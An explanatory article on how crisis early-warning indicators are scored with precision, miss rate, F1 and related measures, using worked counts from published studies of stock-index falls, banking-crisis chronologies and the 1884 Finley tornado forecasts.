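# Scoring crisis warning indicators with precision, miss rate and F1 when crises are rare

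## What a crisis warning indicator is and how its record is counted

A crisis warning indicator is a number tracked over time that triggers an alarm when it crosses a set level, the alarm threshold. It may be a quarterly ratio of lending to national income or a daily estimate of stock-market risk. In each period there is either an alarm or no alarm. To judge the indicator, its builders or critics compare the alarms with a list of past crises and count how often the two match. They usually report the results as precision, the share of alarms that were right; the miss rate, the share of crises that no alarm preceded; and F1, a single figure that combines precision with the share of crises caught.

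Economists began using the method seriously after the emerging-market crises of the 1990s. In *Leading indicators of currency crises* (1998), Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart tracked several economic series, including exports and the gap between the real exchange rate and its trend. They treated any threshold crossing as a signal that a currency crisis might come within 24 months, and set the thresholds to balance false signals against missed crises. In *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work*, Edison extended this system at the US Federal Reserve and found that it anticipated some of the 1997 and 1998 crises fairly well, but had several weaknesses.

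The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble and monitors the others for signs of it, has regularly assessed its members' risks since 2001. *How to Assess Country Risk* (Wiseman, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes how this Vulnerability Exercise grew from 43 countries to 158, with the threshold-crossing method of the 1990s at its core for more than a decade. When they compared that method with newer ones, random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, performed best in most cases, though the old method did in some.

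The best-known warning indicator that central banks use is the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between a country's ratio of credit to national income and its long-run trend. European rules make the gap a starting point for deciding how much extra capital banks must hold against a downturn. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2019) notes that the gap is widely regarded as a good early signal of past banking crises, but also lists its shortcomings. The Bundesbank's *Guide for the countercyclical capital buffer in Germany* suggests a buffer of zero when the gap is 2 percentage points or less. Above that, the suggested buffer rises in a straight line, reaching 2.5% at a gap of 10 points, so a gap of 6 points suggests a buffer of 1.25%. Policymakers may depart from the guide, but if they act on a false alarm, banks must hold extra capital against a crisis that does not come.

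Alessi, Detken and Oprică, in *On the Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Financial Crises*, argue that current models of this slow kind identify a vulnerable state that tends to end in a crisis within, say, three years. They consider predicting the outbreak itself nearly impossible, because very small random events can set a crisis off. Risk managers who hold shares work with horizons of days, but the scoring is the same for both.

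### A record to count

In *Uncertainty in the financial market and application to forecast abnormal financial fluctuations*, Peng, Yang and Zhang (2024) try to forecast "abnormal fluctuations", which they define as two-day falls of more than 5% in a stock index. They test three warning indicators on five indexes (the S&P 500 and NASDAQ in the United States, the FTSE 100 in Britain, the DAX in Germany and the CSI 300 in China) from January 2008 to mid-June 2023. The study is convenient for learning the scores because it gives raw counts for some results and percentages exact enough to recover the counts for the others.

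The indicators share a first step. Peng and colleagues take a window of recent returns, initially 20, cut it into short overlapping blocks, and calculate the average return or the volatility (the size of the swings) of each block. If the results differ a lot between blocks, the market's behaviour is uncertain. One version of the first indicator, mean uncertainty, raises an alarm when the lowest block average drops too far, and the other when the gap between the highest and lowest averages grows too wide. The second indicator, volatility uncertainty, uses the highest block volatility in one version and its ratio to the lowest in the other. The third is based on value at risk, a standard risk measure that estimates the loss an investment should exceed only a small stated share of the time, here 5%. Peng and colleagues compute it from a worst case over the range of plausible volatilities, and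 they keep adjusting the length of the data window so that actual losses exceed the estimate about as often as they should. This indicator raises an alarm when the estimated loss is worse than a 5% fall.

On the S&P 500, the value-at-risk indicator raised 24 alarms, and abnormal fluctuations followed 17 of them. The index had 20 abnormal fluctuations in all. Every common score is calculated by sorting these counts into a table with four cells.

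| | An event followed | No event followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 17 hits | 7 false alarms | 24 alarms |
| No alarm | 3 misses | about 3,900 quiet periods | |
| Total | 20 events | | |

An event is a period that meets the stated definition of a crisis or abnormal fall. A hit is an alarm followed by an event, a false alarm is an alarm not followed by one, and a miss is an event with no alarm before it. The 17 hits are counted in both the row of alarms and the column of events, which assumes that each correct alarm matches exactly one event.

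Peng and colleagues give no figure for the fourth cell, the quiet periods with no warning and no crisis, but it is easy to estimate. The US stock market opens on roughly 252 days a year, so fifteen and a half years hold about 3,900 trading days, and all but a few dozen of them were quiet. Tables in crisis forecasting usually have this shape, with one very large cell and three small ones.

### The scores and their many names

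Each field that forecasts rare events has its own names for the ratios in this table. The terms worth remembering are in the left-hand column below.

| Score | Formula | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | hits / (hits + false alarms) | positive predictive value in medicine, success ratio in meteorology |
| False-alarm ratio | false alarms / (hits + false alarms) | one minus precision |
| Hit rate | hits / (hits + misses) | recall, sensitivity, true positive rate, probability of detection |
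| Miss rate | misses / (hits + misses) | false negative rate, type-1 error rate in the crisis literature |
| False positive rate | false alarms / (false alarms + quiet periods) | fallout, one minus specificity, probability of false detection, type-2 error rate in the crisis literature |
| F1 | 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses) | F-measure, F-score, Dice coefficient |
| F-star | hits / (hits + false alarms + misses) | Jaccard coefficient, threat score, critical success index |
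| Accuracy | (hits + quiet periods) / all periods | fraction correct, percentage correct |

Alessi and colleagues, like much of the crisis literature, call a missed crisis a type-1 error and a false alarm a type-2 error. A statistician who takes "no crisis" as the default hypothesis would number them the other way round. Names also vary within a single field. *Hazards Assessment Verification for Heavy Precipitation* (2008), a page from the US weather service, calls accuracy the "hit rate" and uses "false alarm rate" for what other meteorologists call the false-alarm ratio. It is therefore safer to identify a rate by its denominator than by its name.

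The value-at-risk indicator raised 24 alarms, and 17 of them were hits, so its precision is 70.8%. The other 7 were false alarms, which makes the false-alarm ratio 29.2%. The hit rate is 17 out of 20 events, or 85%, and the miss rate is 3 out of 20, or 15%. With so few events, each further miss would add five percentage points to the miss rate. The false positive rate is the 7 false alarms divided by the roughly 3,900 days without an event, or about 0.2%. Crisis researchers often divide the false positive rate by the hit rate to get the noise-to-signal ratio.

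F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate, which is one divided by the average of their reciprocals. The reciprocals of precision (0.7083) and hit rate (0.85) are 1.412 and 1.176. Their average is 1.294, and 1 / 1.294 is 0.773. The formula in the table gives the same result directly from the counts, as 34 / (34 + 7 + 3), or 34 / 44. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, points to a version that is easier to remember, hits divided by the average of the number of alarms and the number of events. With 17 hits, 24 alarms and 20 events, this is 17 / 22, or 0.773.

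### Why a harmonic mean, and a plainer alternative

The ordinary average of 70.8% and 85% is 77.9%, close to the harmonic mean of 77.3%. The choice of mean matters when precision and hit rate are far apart. An indicator that raises an alarm every day would have a hit rate of 100%, but its precision on the S&P 500 record would be 20 events in 3,900 days, about 0.5%. The ordinary average of the two is 50%, even though the indicator carries no information. The harmonic mean is 1%. The Stanford NLP group's online chapter on evaluating search engines makes the same argument with documents. If one document in 10,000 is relevant, a search that returns everything has an ordinary average of 50% and a harmonic mean of 0.02%. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, so sacrificing one for the other cannot raise it much.

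One complaint about an F1 score such as 0.773 is that it is not a proportion of anything in particular. Precision estimates the chance of an event given an alarm, and the hit rate estimates the chance of an alarm given an event, but an average of the two is not the chance of anything. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020) address this in *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* with a small change to the formula. Their measure, F* (F-star), is the share of hits among all occasions with an alarm, an event, or both. For the value-at-risk indicator, there were 17 + 7 + 3 = 27 such occasions, so F* is 17 / 27, or 0.63.

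A reader can calculate F-star from a published F1 without the counts, because F-star equals F1 / (2 − F1). Here that gives 0.773 / 1.227, or 0.63. The two measures always rise and fall together, so they rank indicators in the same order on a given record. But an F1 of 0.77 can suggest that the indicator was right about three-quarters of the time, whereas it correctly warned of a crisis in 63% of the 27 cases that involved a warning, a crisis or both. Hand and colleagues also mention the number of hits per mistake, which is 17 / 10, or 1.7. Either figure gives a reader a better idea of the record than F1 does.

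Meteorologists have long used the same share under the names threat score and critical success index. *Forecast verification*, an online guide that meteorologists maintain, describes it as accuracy with the correct "no" forecasts removed, and adds that it does not distinguish the source of the error. The same is true of F1, because false alarms and misses have equal weight in both formulas. An indicator with 17 hits, 3 false alarms and 7 misses would have the same F1 as the value-at-risk indicator, 0.773, although it would have missed 7 of 24 crises and the value-at-risk indicator missed 3 of 20. A central bank that fears a banking crisis without warning far more than an unnecessary precaution would not consider the two records equal.

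Of Powers's objections to F1, the most relevant to crises is that it leaves out quiet periods in which the indicator correctly gave no warning. Adding a thousand such days to the sample would not change F1. Hand and colleagues think this is reasonable when the quiet cases can't be counted or don't matter, as with legitimate transactions in fraud detection, but less so in medicine, where telling healthy patients that they are healthy is part of the job. Crisis warning seems closer to fraud detection. The number of quiet periods depends heavily on whether one counts in days or quarters, and a score that leaves this number out at least doesn't vary with it. F1 still depends on how rare crises are in the sample, because precision does.

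The counts also show something that the averages in the study hide. For the S&P 500, the five versions of the three indicators compare like this, with the counts for the last three indicators in the table worked back from the published percentages:

| Indicator | Alarms | Hits | False alarms | Misses | F1 | F-star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk | 24 | 17 | 7 | 3 | 0.773 | 0.630 |
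| Lowest block average | 23 | 14 | 9 | 6 | 0.651 | 0.483 |
| Gap between block averages | 29 | 20 | 9 | 0 | 0.816 | 0.690 |
| Highest block volatility | 26 | 18 | 8 | 2 | 0.783 | 0.643 |
| Ratio of block volatilities | 8 | 5 | 3 | 15 | 0.357 | 0.217 |

Peng and colleagues recommend the value-at-risk indicator as the most accurate of the set, but it came third on the S&P 500. The gap between block averages missed no events, but it raised two more false alarms. Decent precision can conceal a high miss rate. For the ratio of volatilities, 62.5% of alarms were right, but it had an alarm for only a quarter of the events.

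The case for value at risk rests on the other markets. Its F1 averages 0.756 over the five indexes, while the F1 for the gap between block averages drops to 0.319 on the Chinese index and averages about 0.65. Powers warns against averaging F-scores because each is a proportion of a different total, but the recommendation also holds when the recovered counts for all five indexes are added up. Value at risk then has 125 hits, 66 false alarms and 19 misses, which gives an F1 of 0.746. The next best indicator, the highest block volatility, reaches 0.678.

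### Why nobody should use accuracy

Accuracy, the share of all periods that the indicator got right, is the score most people would think of first, but it is a very poor one when events are rare. The standard example is a set of tornado forecasts that John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued in the spring of 1884 for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results into a four-cell table: 28 tornado forecasts that came true, 72 that did not, 23 tornadoes that Finley did not forecast, and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. Finley was right in 2,708 of 2,803 forecasts, an accuracy of 96.6%.

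Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2% of the time. Finley's own forecasts scored lower on the measure he had chosen.

Finley made 95 errors, of which 72 were false alarms and 23 were misses. If he had never raised an alarm, he would have made 51 errors, because he would have missed all 51 events (28 hits plus 23 misses). The 23 misses count as errors either way, so never raising an alarm gives higher accuracy whenever false alarms outnumber hits, that is, whenever precision is below one half. Suppose an indicator warned of all 20 crises in a record and also raised 30 false alarms. Most finance ministries would want it, but it would be less accurate than an indicator that never raised an alarm. Even when an indicator is more accurate than that, the difference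 can be small. The value-at-risk indicator on the S&P 500 made 10 errors in about 3,900 days, for an accuracy of 99.7%. An indicator that never raised an alarm would have made 20 errors, for an accuracy of 99.5%.

Finley scores much worse on the other ratios. His precision was 28%, his hit rate 55%, his miss rate 45% and his F1 0.371. A forecaster who never issues a warning has no hits, so the hit rate and F1 are both zero, as they should be. Gilbert proposed judging Finley by hits divided by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses, which gives 28/123, or 0.228. This ratio is F-star. Murphy traces how meteorologists reinvented it in 1949 as the threat score and again in the 1970s as the critical success index.

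Gilbert himself was not satisfied with this score, since it tends to be higher for common phenomena than for rare ones. He subtracted the hits expected from random guessing, fewer than two in Finley's case, and got 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce, writing the same year, subtracted the false positive rate from the hit rate and got 0.523. Correct calculations from the same four counts therefore gave 0.966, 0.523 and 0.216 within the year.

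People in the dispute argued about how to use the counts and mostly took the counts themselves as given. Finley had been more careful about the counts than his choice of score suggests. He counted a tornado forecast as correct only if a funnel cloud's path lay clearly inside the district during the hours the forecast covered, and he admitted that his reports, from some 800 stations, were incomplete and too few for the territory. Some of his 72 false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody saw.

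## Deciding which periods count as crises

Financial crises have no clear boundaries, so someone has to decide how far prices must fall, or how many banks must fail, before a period counts as a crisis. Every score depends on that decision. Some researchers apply a numerical rule to market prices, while others use lists that experts have compiled from the historical record.

### Rules that use prices

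The simplest rule is to count any fall of a set size as a crisis, such as the 5% over two days that Peng and colleagues use. Anyone with the price data can apply it the same day, but it needs careful wording. Peng and colleagues' main text describes a fall over two days, while their table of terms describes two consecutive days on which the decline exceeds 5%, which could mean 5% on each day. Back-to-back falls of that size are so rare that only the first reading can produce 20 events on the S&P 500.

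A fixed threshold also marks a rarer event in some markets than in others. The published percentages imply 20 events on the S&P 500 and 52 on the Chinese CSI 300 over the same fifteen and a half years. Labeling the most extreme returns in each market instead, say the worst 0.5% of two-day returns, would give each index 19 or 20 events. But even an index that never fell by more than 2% would have that many, and the analyst would set the base rate by choosing the percentile. *Optimizing Credit Gaps for Predicting Financial Crises* (Beltran, Jahan-Parvar and Paine, 2021) cites a study that treats the top tenth of a financial stress index as crisis periods, so one period in ten is an event by definition.

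Both rules can miss a slow decline. An index that loses 1% a day for a month never has a two-day fall of more than 2%, yet it ends about 19% lower. Many stock-market studies therefore measure the drawdown, the distance from a recent peak. *Are Crises Predictable?* (Wang and Zong, 2020) describes the usual version, CMAX, which is today's index divided by its highest value over a past window. If the peak was 4,000 and the index is now 3,000, CMAX is 0.75. A period becomes an event when CMAX drops a set number of standard deviations below its own average. *An Integrated Early Warning System for Stock Market Turbulence* (Wang, Zong and Ma, 2019) lists published studies that use 2, 2.5 and 3. Suppose the average is 0.92 and the standard deviation 0.07. The thresholds are then 0.78, 0.745 and 0.71, and the 25% fall above counts as a crisis only under the first. CMAX also stays low until the index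 recovers or the old peak drops out of the window, so the rule keeps marking events after the fall has ended.

Currency crises need a different measure because a government whose currency is under attack can let it fall, spend foreign reserves to support it, or raise interest rates. An index of exchange-market pressure combines all three. One version that Wang and Zong give adds the percentage fall in the currency, the percentage loss of reserves, and the rise in the interest rate, with the last two rescaled so that each varies as much as the exchange rate does. The index therefore picks up attacks that a government fought off by spending heavily from its reserves or raising interest rates sharply, which a rule based only on depreciation, such as Reinhart and Rogoff's 15% threshold, would miss.

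The cutoff is again a number of standard deviations above the mean, ranging from 1.5 to 3 according to Wang and colleagues. If the index followed a normal distribution, a cutoff of 1.5 would label 6.7% of months as crises, or one every 15 months. A cutoff of 3 would label about 0.13%, or one month in 62 years. Real currency data have more extreme months than a normal distribution, so the gap between these rates is smaller in practice, but researchers predicting "currency crises" may still be predicting events that differ greatly in how rare they are.

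Wang and colleagues fit a model in which the stock market switches between a calm and a turbulent state, and they call a day a crisis when the estimated probability of turbulence passes a cutoff that an algorithm keeps recalculating. However, they also use that probability as an input to the neural network that forecasts the next day's label. Turbulence usually lasts more than a day, so some of the 96.6% accuracy they report probably comes from using today's turbulence to predict tomorrow's. Hennig, Iossifov and Varghese (2023), in *Predicting Financial Crises*, raise the same concern about crisis lists that use asset prices, since their own indicator consists of asset prices.

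### Lists that experts compile

Most researchers take their list of banking crises from a published chronology. The most widely used is the one Luc Laeven and Fabian Valencia first published at the IMF in 2008. They require both clear distress in the banking system, such as runs, losses and liquidations, and significant government intervention in response. The crisis starts in the first quarter in which both conditions hold. Chaudron and de Haan (2014), in *Identifying and dating systemic banking crises*, write that "significant" means at least three of six kinds of measure, which include deposit freezes and nationalisations.

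Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, in their 2009 history of financial crises, set a lower threshold. They count any bank run that leads to the closure, merger or public takeover of even one institution. Without a run, they count the closure or large-scale rescue of an important institution that starts a string of similar cases, but as Chaudron and de Haan point out, they don't say what makes an institution important. They drew heavily on an older list by Gerard Caprio and Daniela Klingebiel, who relied on expert judgement to identify banking systems that had lost all or most of their net worth.

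In 2017, the ECB and the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, published a database of European crises that combines a financial stress index with the judgement of national authorities. *Outliers Do Matter* (Širaňová and Zeleňák, 2021) notes that the database separates crises with domestic causes from those that came from abroad. This matters for a domestic indicator such as the credit-to-GDP gap, because a crisis from abroad can occur without a local lending boom before it.

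Experts can consider information that prices don't show, such as a secret rescue that becomes public years later. They can also tell a banking crisis from an ordinary fall in the stock market. But their judgments are subjective, and Baron, Verner and Xiong (2020) try to reduce this subjectivity in *Banking Crises without Panics*. They collected bank share prices for 46 countries from 1870 to 2016, many of them by hand from old newspapers, and looked for years in which bank shares fell by more than 30%. They then checked the historical record for panics and widespread bank failures, and used all three criteria to make a new list of crises.

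The new list includes crises that the earlier lists missed. Canada in the 1930s had no panic and only one bank failure, but its big banks suffered very large losses. An alarm for Canada in 1929 would count as a false alarm under the older lists but a hit under the new one. The 30% threshold for a bank equity crash also has borderline cases. In the United States in 1920 and 1921, many banks failed and credit contracted sharply, but bank shares fell by less than 30%, so the episode does not count as a crash.

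### How far the lists disagree

Chaudron and de Haan compared three chronologies for 99 countries from 1976 to 2004, or 2,871 country-years. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two lists agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

| Lists compared | Crisis years on the first | Crisis years on the second | On both | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
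| Caprio and Klingebiel (updated, all crises) and Reinhart and Rogoff | 484 | 467 | 408 | 0.83 |
| Caprio and Klingebiel (updated, systemic crises) and Laeven and Valencia | 435 | 353 | 239 | 0.54 |
| Laeven and Valencia and Reinhart and Rogoff | 353 | 467 | 229 | 0.49 |

The high agreement in the first row is expected because one list is a main source for the other. The two lists in the last row give the same label to 87% of country-years, but nearly all of those are quiet years, so this figure is as unhelpful as Finley's accuracy.

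An indicator that raised an alarm in exactly the 353 country-years on Laeven and Valencia's list would score perfectly against that list. Against Reinhart and Rogoff's list, it would have a precision of 65% (229 of 353), a miss rate of 51% (238 of 467) and an F1 of 0.56. This comparison is a little unfair because Reinhart and Rogoff include crises that were not systemic. But even against the systemic crises on the updated Caprio and Klingebiel list, the same indicator would have an F1 of only 0.61.

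Much of the disagreement between crisis lists is about dates. Caprio's list dates the American savings and loan crisis to 1988–1991, while Reinhart and Rogoff start it in 1984 and Laeven and Valencia confine it to 1988. In a table of German crises in Baron's *Identifying Banking Crises*, one chronology starts the interwar crisis in 1929 and two others start it in 1931. Boyd, De Nicolò and Loukoianova (2010) compared four lists in *Banking Crises and Crisis Dating* and found that any two disagreed on between 23% and 49.5% of crisis start years. All four agreed on only 41 start dates.

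Širaňová and Zeleňák are more optimistic. When they compared only the starting years of crises, the kappa between Laeven and Valencia's list and Reinhart and Rogoff's was 0.59, and it rose to 0.99 when they allowed starts to differ by a year. The 0.99 is too high. Reinhart and Rogoff had 62 starts with no match in the same year, and allowing a year's difference can have matched at most 17 of them, yet the looser comparison shows none unmatched. Counting the other 45 as unmatched gives a kappa of about 0.76. That is still a large improvement, so a year's tolerance removes much of the disagreement, but not disagreement over whether there was a crisis at all.

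The choice of list can change how good an indicator looks. Boyd and colleagues ran the same regressions under all four lists. Deposit insurance appeared to make crises significantly more likely under three of them but not the fourth. In a companion paper that used only the first year of each crisis, economic growth and real interest rates were the only variables that mattered in every version. Širaňová and Zeleňák made a similar comparison for the indicators that the European Commission uses to monitor economic imbalances. The weak indicators were mostly weak under every list, but the results for the apparently good ones varied, often because a few crises appeared on one list and not another.

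Beltran and colleagues found more stable results. They score credit gaps by their false alarms and missed crises, and the results were similar when they replaced their list of 39 crises with a narrower list of 28 that excluded crises from abroad. Part of the reason may be that half of the 28 advanced-economy crises on their main list date from 2007 and 2008, and few people would dispute those.

### Moving the line

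The next table keeps the value-at-risk indicator's 24 alarms on the S&P 500 the same and makes two hypothetical changes to the definition of an event. The looser rule, perhaps a fall of 4%, turns 5 of the 7 false alarms into hits and adds 10 events that no alarm preceded. The stricter rule, perhaps a fall of 7%, removes 8 of the 20 events, 6 of which had a warning.

| | Published rule | Looser rule | Stricter rule |
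|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 17 | 22 | 11 |
| False alarms | 7 | 2 | 13 |
| Misses | 3 | 13 | 1 |
| Events | 20 | 35 | 12 |
| Precision | 70.8% | 91.7% | 45.8% |
| Miss rate | 15.0% | 37.1% | 8.3% |
| F1 | 0.773 | 0.746 | 0.611 |

Loosening the rule for which periods count as crises raises both precision and the miss rate, so an author who quotes only one of them can easily make an indicator look better than it is. The same author could truthfully report that 92% of alarms were right under the looser rule, or that the indicator missed only one crisis in twelve under the stricter one.

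F1 barely changes under the looser rule because two effects nearly cancel. F1 is the number of hits divided by the average of the number of alarms and the number of events. Turning a false alarm into an event adds one to the hits and half to the average, which raises F1. Adding an event that had no warning adds half to the average and nothing to the hits, which lowers it. With 5 converted false alarms, F1 would be 0.772 if the rule also added 8 unwarned events, but 0.638 if it added 20. A steady F1 therefore doesn't prove that the labels don't matter.

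The precision of the same set of signals can change a lot depending on which periods count as crises. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* (2016), Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues looked for strongly rising variability in 115 years of the Dow Jones index and found 16 signals. Five came before the four major crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. Four more came before lesser crises, including the Panic of 1907 and a 1983 crisis in Israel. The other seven were false alarms. Precision is 31% if only the major crashes count and 56% if the lesser crises count too.

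The second figure has a limitation. The study's table lists the recorded crisis nearest to each signal, so a minor crisis without a signal has no row, and the miss rate for minor crises cannot be calculated. The study also seems to count an Israeli crisis as an event for an American index only because a signal came shortly before it.

### Events and episodes

The 20 events on the S&P 500 come from fewer than 20 crises. The index fell by 9.5% on 12 March 2020 and by 12% on 16 March, two trading days later, in the same panic. Several more of the two-day falls belong to the autumn of 2008. One bad day can also count twice. If the index falls by 6% on a Tuesday and hardly moves on Monday or Wednesday, the two-day returns ending on Tuesday and Wednesday both cross the threshold, unless the analyst skips overlapping periods.

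Suppose, for illustration, that the 20 events form five episodes: nine events in 2008, five in 2020 and two in each of three smaller scares. The 3 misses could all lie in the middle of the 2008 crash, after the indicator had given a warning, in which case it missed no episode. Or they could be the first falls of three different episodes, in which case the indicator reacted only once prices were dropping and failed to anticipate the start of three crises out of five. The published miss rate is 15% in both cases. Peng and colleagues also have a separate, more severe alarm for financial crises, and on the S&P 500 they report it for only two dates, 23 September 2008 and 16 March 2020. If only those count as crises, the record contains two, which is very few for estimating anything.

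If every crisis year counts as an event, one long banking crisis can count several times. The savings and loan crisis counts eight times on Reinhart and Rogoff's list and once on Laeven and Valencia's. Many researchers therefore keep only the first year or, like Beltran and colleagues, ignore signals in the two years after a crisis begins, when economic data are erratic. Boyd and colleagues object to dropping the later years because this requires deciding how long each crisis lasted and discards 10 to 15% of the available data.

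Crises also cluster across countries. Of the 53 crises in Hennig and colleagues' sample, 25 began between 2007 and 2009. An indicator that happened to be high in most rich countries in 2006 would do well on nearly half the crises because of one global event.

### Labels come later

A crisis label in today's data may not have existed when an indicator gave its warning. Laeven and Valencia, for example, have refined their list over several editions. Boyd and colleagues argue that all four of the lists they studied date the government's response to a crisis rather than the crisis itself. They show that a sharp drop in bank lending growth in one year predicts the start or continuation of a listed crisis in the next. Baron and colleagues find that bank shares had already fallen by 30% about three months before the starting dates in Reinhart and Rogoff. This estimate is cautious because Baron and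 colleagues assumed that every listed crisis began in January. If an indicator's warning window is short, a three-month difference in the starting date can change whether an alarm counts as early or late.

A numerical rule can also reclassify past months if its cutoff is calculated from the whole sample. For example, if a currency-pressure index has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 over 120 months, a cutoff of three standard deviations above the mean is 6, and a month with a reading of 6.5 counts as a crisis. If the next month has a reading of 20, the standard deviation rises to about 2.7 and the cutoff to about 8.2, so the earlier month no longer counts as a crisis. An alarm that preceded it would change from a hit to a false alarm. A fixed cutoff, such as a 5% fall, doesn't have this defect, which is one of the better arguments for it.

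### The prosecutor's fallacy

Looking only at crisis periods is a worse error than misclassifying them. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, argue that ecologists do something similar to the prosecutor's fallacy when they test warning signals on famous historical collapses. The fallacy is to confuse the chance that an innocent person matches the evidence with the chance that a matching person is innocent. In 1968 the California Supreme Court reversed a conviction that rested on a mathematician's claim that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description. The prosecution had treated this as the chance that the defendant was innocent, even though several people in a city of millions may fit a description.

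The signals are rising variance and rising autocorrelation, which is the tendency of each value to resemble the one before it. In theory, both increase as a lake, fishery or climate system slowly approaches a tipping point. Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations that were not approaching any tipping point, with random births and deaths and constant parameters. A population normally stayed near a stable size, but it died out if it fell by chance below a critical number. This happened in 266 runs. The paper gives the total as 20,000 runs in one place and 1,000 in another, and the larger number fits better with the rate of about 1% given elsewhere.

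They then selected cases as a historian of collapses would, taking the 266 runs that had collapsed and keeping the data from just before each collapse, while the population was still above the critical number. They calculated variance and autocorrelation over a moving window and measured the trend in each with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise. Compared with a random sample of all the runs, the collapsed runs were clearly skewed towards positive values. Many showed the textbook warning of an approaching tipping point, although no tipping point was approaching. A second model with different population dynamics showed the same bias.

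The reason is that a stable system pulls the population back towards its usual size. The population can escape only through a quick run of bad luck, and several steps in the same direction look like rising autocorrelation and variance. Boettiger and Hastings argue that the signal was not right just because these populations did collapse, since a collapse was still unlikely at the time of the forecast and most such excursions turn back. Their follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), showed that large excursions that do turn back can produce the same misleading pattern.

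They also fitted a model of a system approaching a tipping point to each of the 266 runs, and none of the estimates indicated that a system was approaching one. This method did better than the simple trends, though they warn that the bias can still affect it. Cutting the data off earlier does not solve the problem, because nobody knows in advance where the final excursion begins. They recommend repeated experiments, which economists cannot run on banking systems.

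A study that looks only at known collapses fills in just the events column of the four-cell table. It can give a hit rate but not precision, because it has no false alarms to count. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), a study of honeybee colonies, avoids this problem by testing whether the signals separate colonies that later collapsed from colonies that survived. Guttal and colleagues also avoided it by searching the whole 115 years. If they had examined only the four major crashes, they would have reported a perfect record and left out the seven false alarms.

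Peng and colleagues count false alarms for their ordinary 5% warning, but their crisis-level alarm is open to this objection. In September 2008, their value-at-risk estimate for the S&P 500 worsened from −3.8% to −8.4% within days. They used this episode to set the rule for the alarm, which requires a drop of about 4 points that ends at or near −10%. They then applied the rule to data that include September 2008. They report a precision of 100% and leave the miss rate blank.

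## Matching alarms to crises, and what to do with late ones

To match alarms to crises, researchers fix a warning window, the period before a crisis in which an alarm counts as a hit. They need this rule because an alarm in March followed by a market crash in June could be a good warning or a coincidence.

### How far ahead a warning should come

The window needs a far limit because every market falls eventually. Without one, an analyst who predicted a crash every January would always be counted as right. The window also needs a near limit because people need time to act on a warning.

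Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart counted a currency-crisis signal as correct if a crisis followed within 24 months. In that time a government can rebuild its reserves or let an overvalued currency fall gradually. They set no minimum lead time, so an alarm one month before a crisis counted as much as one 20 months before.

Drehmann and Juselius (2012), in *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, a draft from the Bank for International Settlements, base both limits on a signal's timing on what regulators can do. Banks have a year to comply when a regulator raises the countercyclical buffer, credit data arrive late, and policymakers like to watch a trend for a while before they respond. The introduction therefore asks for a signal at least one and a half to two years before a crisis, though the section on timing accepts one year. The far limit is five years, because booms are popular and a regulator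 who restrains one too early may lose political support before the danger arrives.

Their main results do not apply the near limit, however, so a signal counts as correct if a crisis comes at any point in the next five years, including the next quarter. They measure each indicator by the probability that it was higher in a random pre-crisis quarter than in a random quiet one, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The credit-to-GDP gap scores 0.93, the debt service ratio (the share of borrowers' income spent on interest and repayments) 0.91, and growth in national income 0.75.

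Drehmann and Juselius then score each of the 20 quarters before a crisis separately. Income growth does no better than chance in almost every quarter, and they call its earlier score an artefact of the flexible window. The credit gap stays at around 0.8 throughout. The debt service ratio scores about 0.9 in the last quarter before a crisis, which is too late to raise the buffer by the draft's own standard, and its score falls steadily further out. The published version, *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), also finds that the credit gap works better at long horizons and the debt service ratio at short ones.

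Stock-index warnings work on a very different time scale. Peng and colleagues aim for two days' warning, which is plenty for a fund manager who can sell futures in minutes but useless to a bank regulator. They do not state how many days may pass between an alarm and the fall it predicts. Their value-at-risk indicator raised an alarm on the FTSE 100 on 11 September 2008, eight trading days before the date they give for the crash. As a warning of that crash, the alarm is a hit with a two-week window and a false alarm with a two-day one.

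A wide window also makes it easier to be right by luck. Banking crises in Drehmann and Juselius's sample come once every 20 to 25 years. With one crisis every 20 years, a five-year window covers a quarter of the time, so alarms raised on random dates would have a precision of 25%. The figure is 10% with a 24-month window and 5% with a one-year window. So a precision of 30% is unimpressive with a five-year window but very good with a one-year window.

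### Three ways to score a late alarm

Suppose an index had 10 events. An indicator warned of 6 in time, raised its alarm a day late for 3, and raised none for the other. It also raised 4 alarms unrelated to any event, for a total of 13 alarms. Its scores depend on how the analyst treats the 3 late alarms.

| Treatment of late alarms | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Miss rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
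| Strict scoring | 6 | 7 | 4 | 46% | 40% | 0.52 |
| Count them as hits | 9 | 4 | 1 | 69% | 10% | 0.78 |
| Discard them, keep the misses | 6 | 4 | 4 | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Discard them and their events | 6 | 4 | 1 | 60% | 14% | 0.71 |

Strict scoring counts each late alarm twice, as a false alarm because no event followed it and as a miss because no alarm preceded the event. The numbers of alarms and events don't change between the first two rows, so F1 differs only because the number of hits does. Each late alarm counted as a hit raises F1 by 0.087.

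Strict scoring counts a late alarm twice, as a missed crisis and as a false alarm. This is fair for an investor, because someone who sells on a late alarm has already suffered the fall and then loses again by selling at a low price. Strict scoring is the right rule for anyone who has to act before the event.

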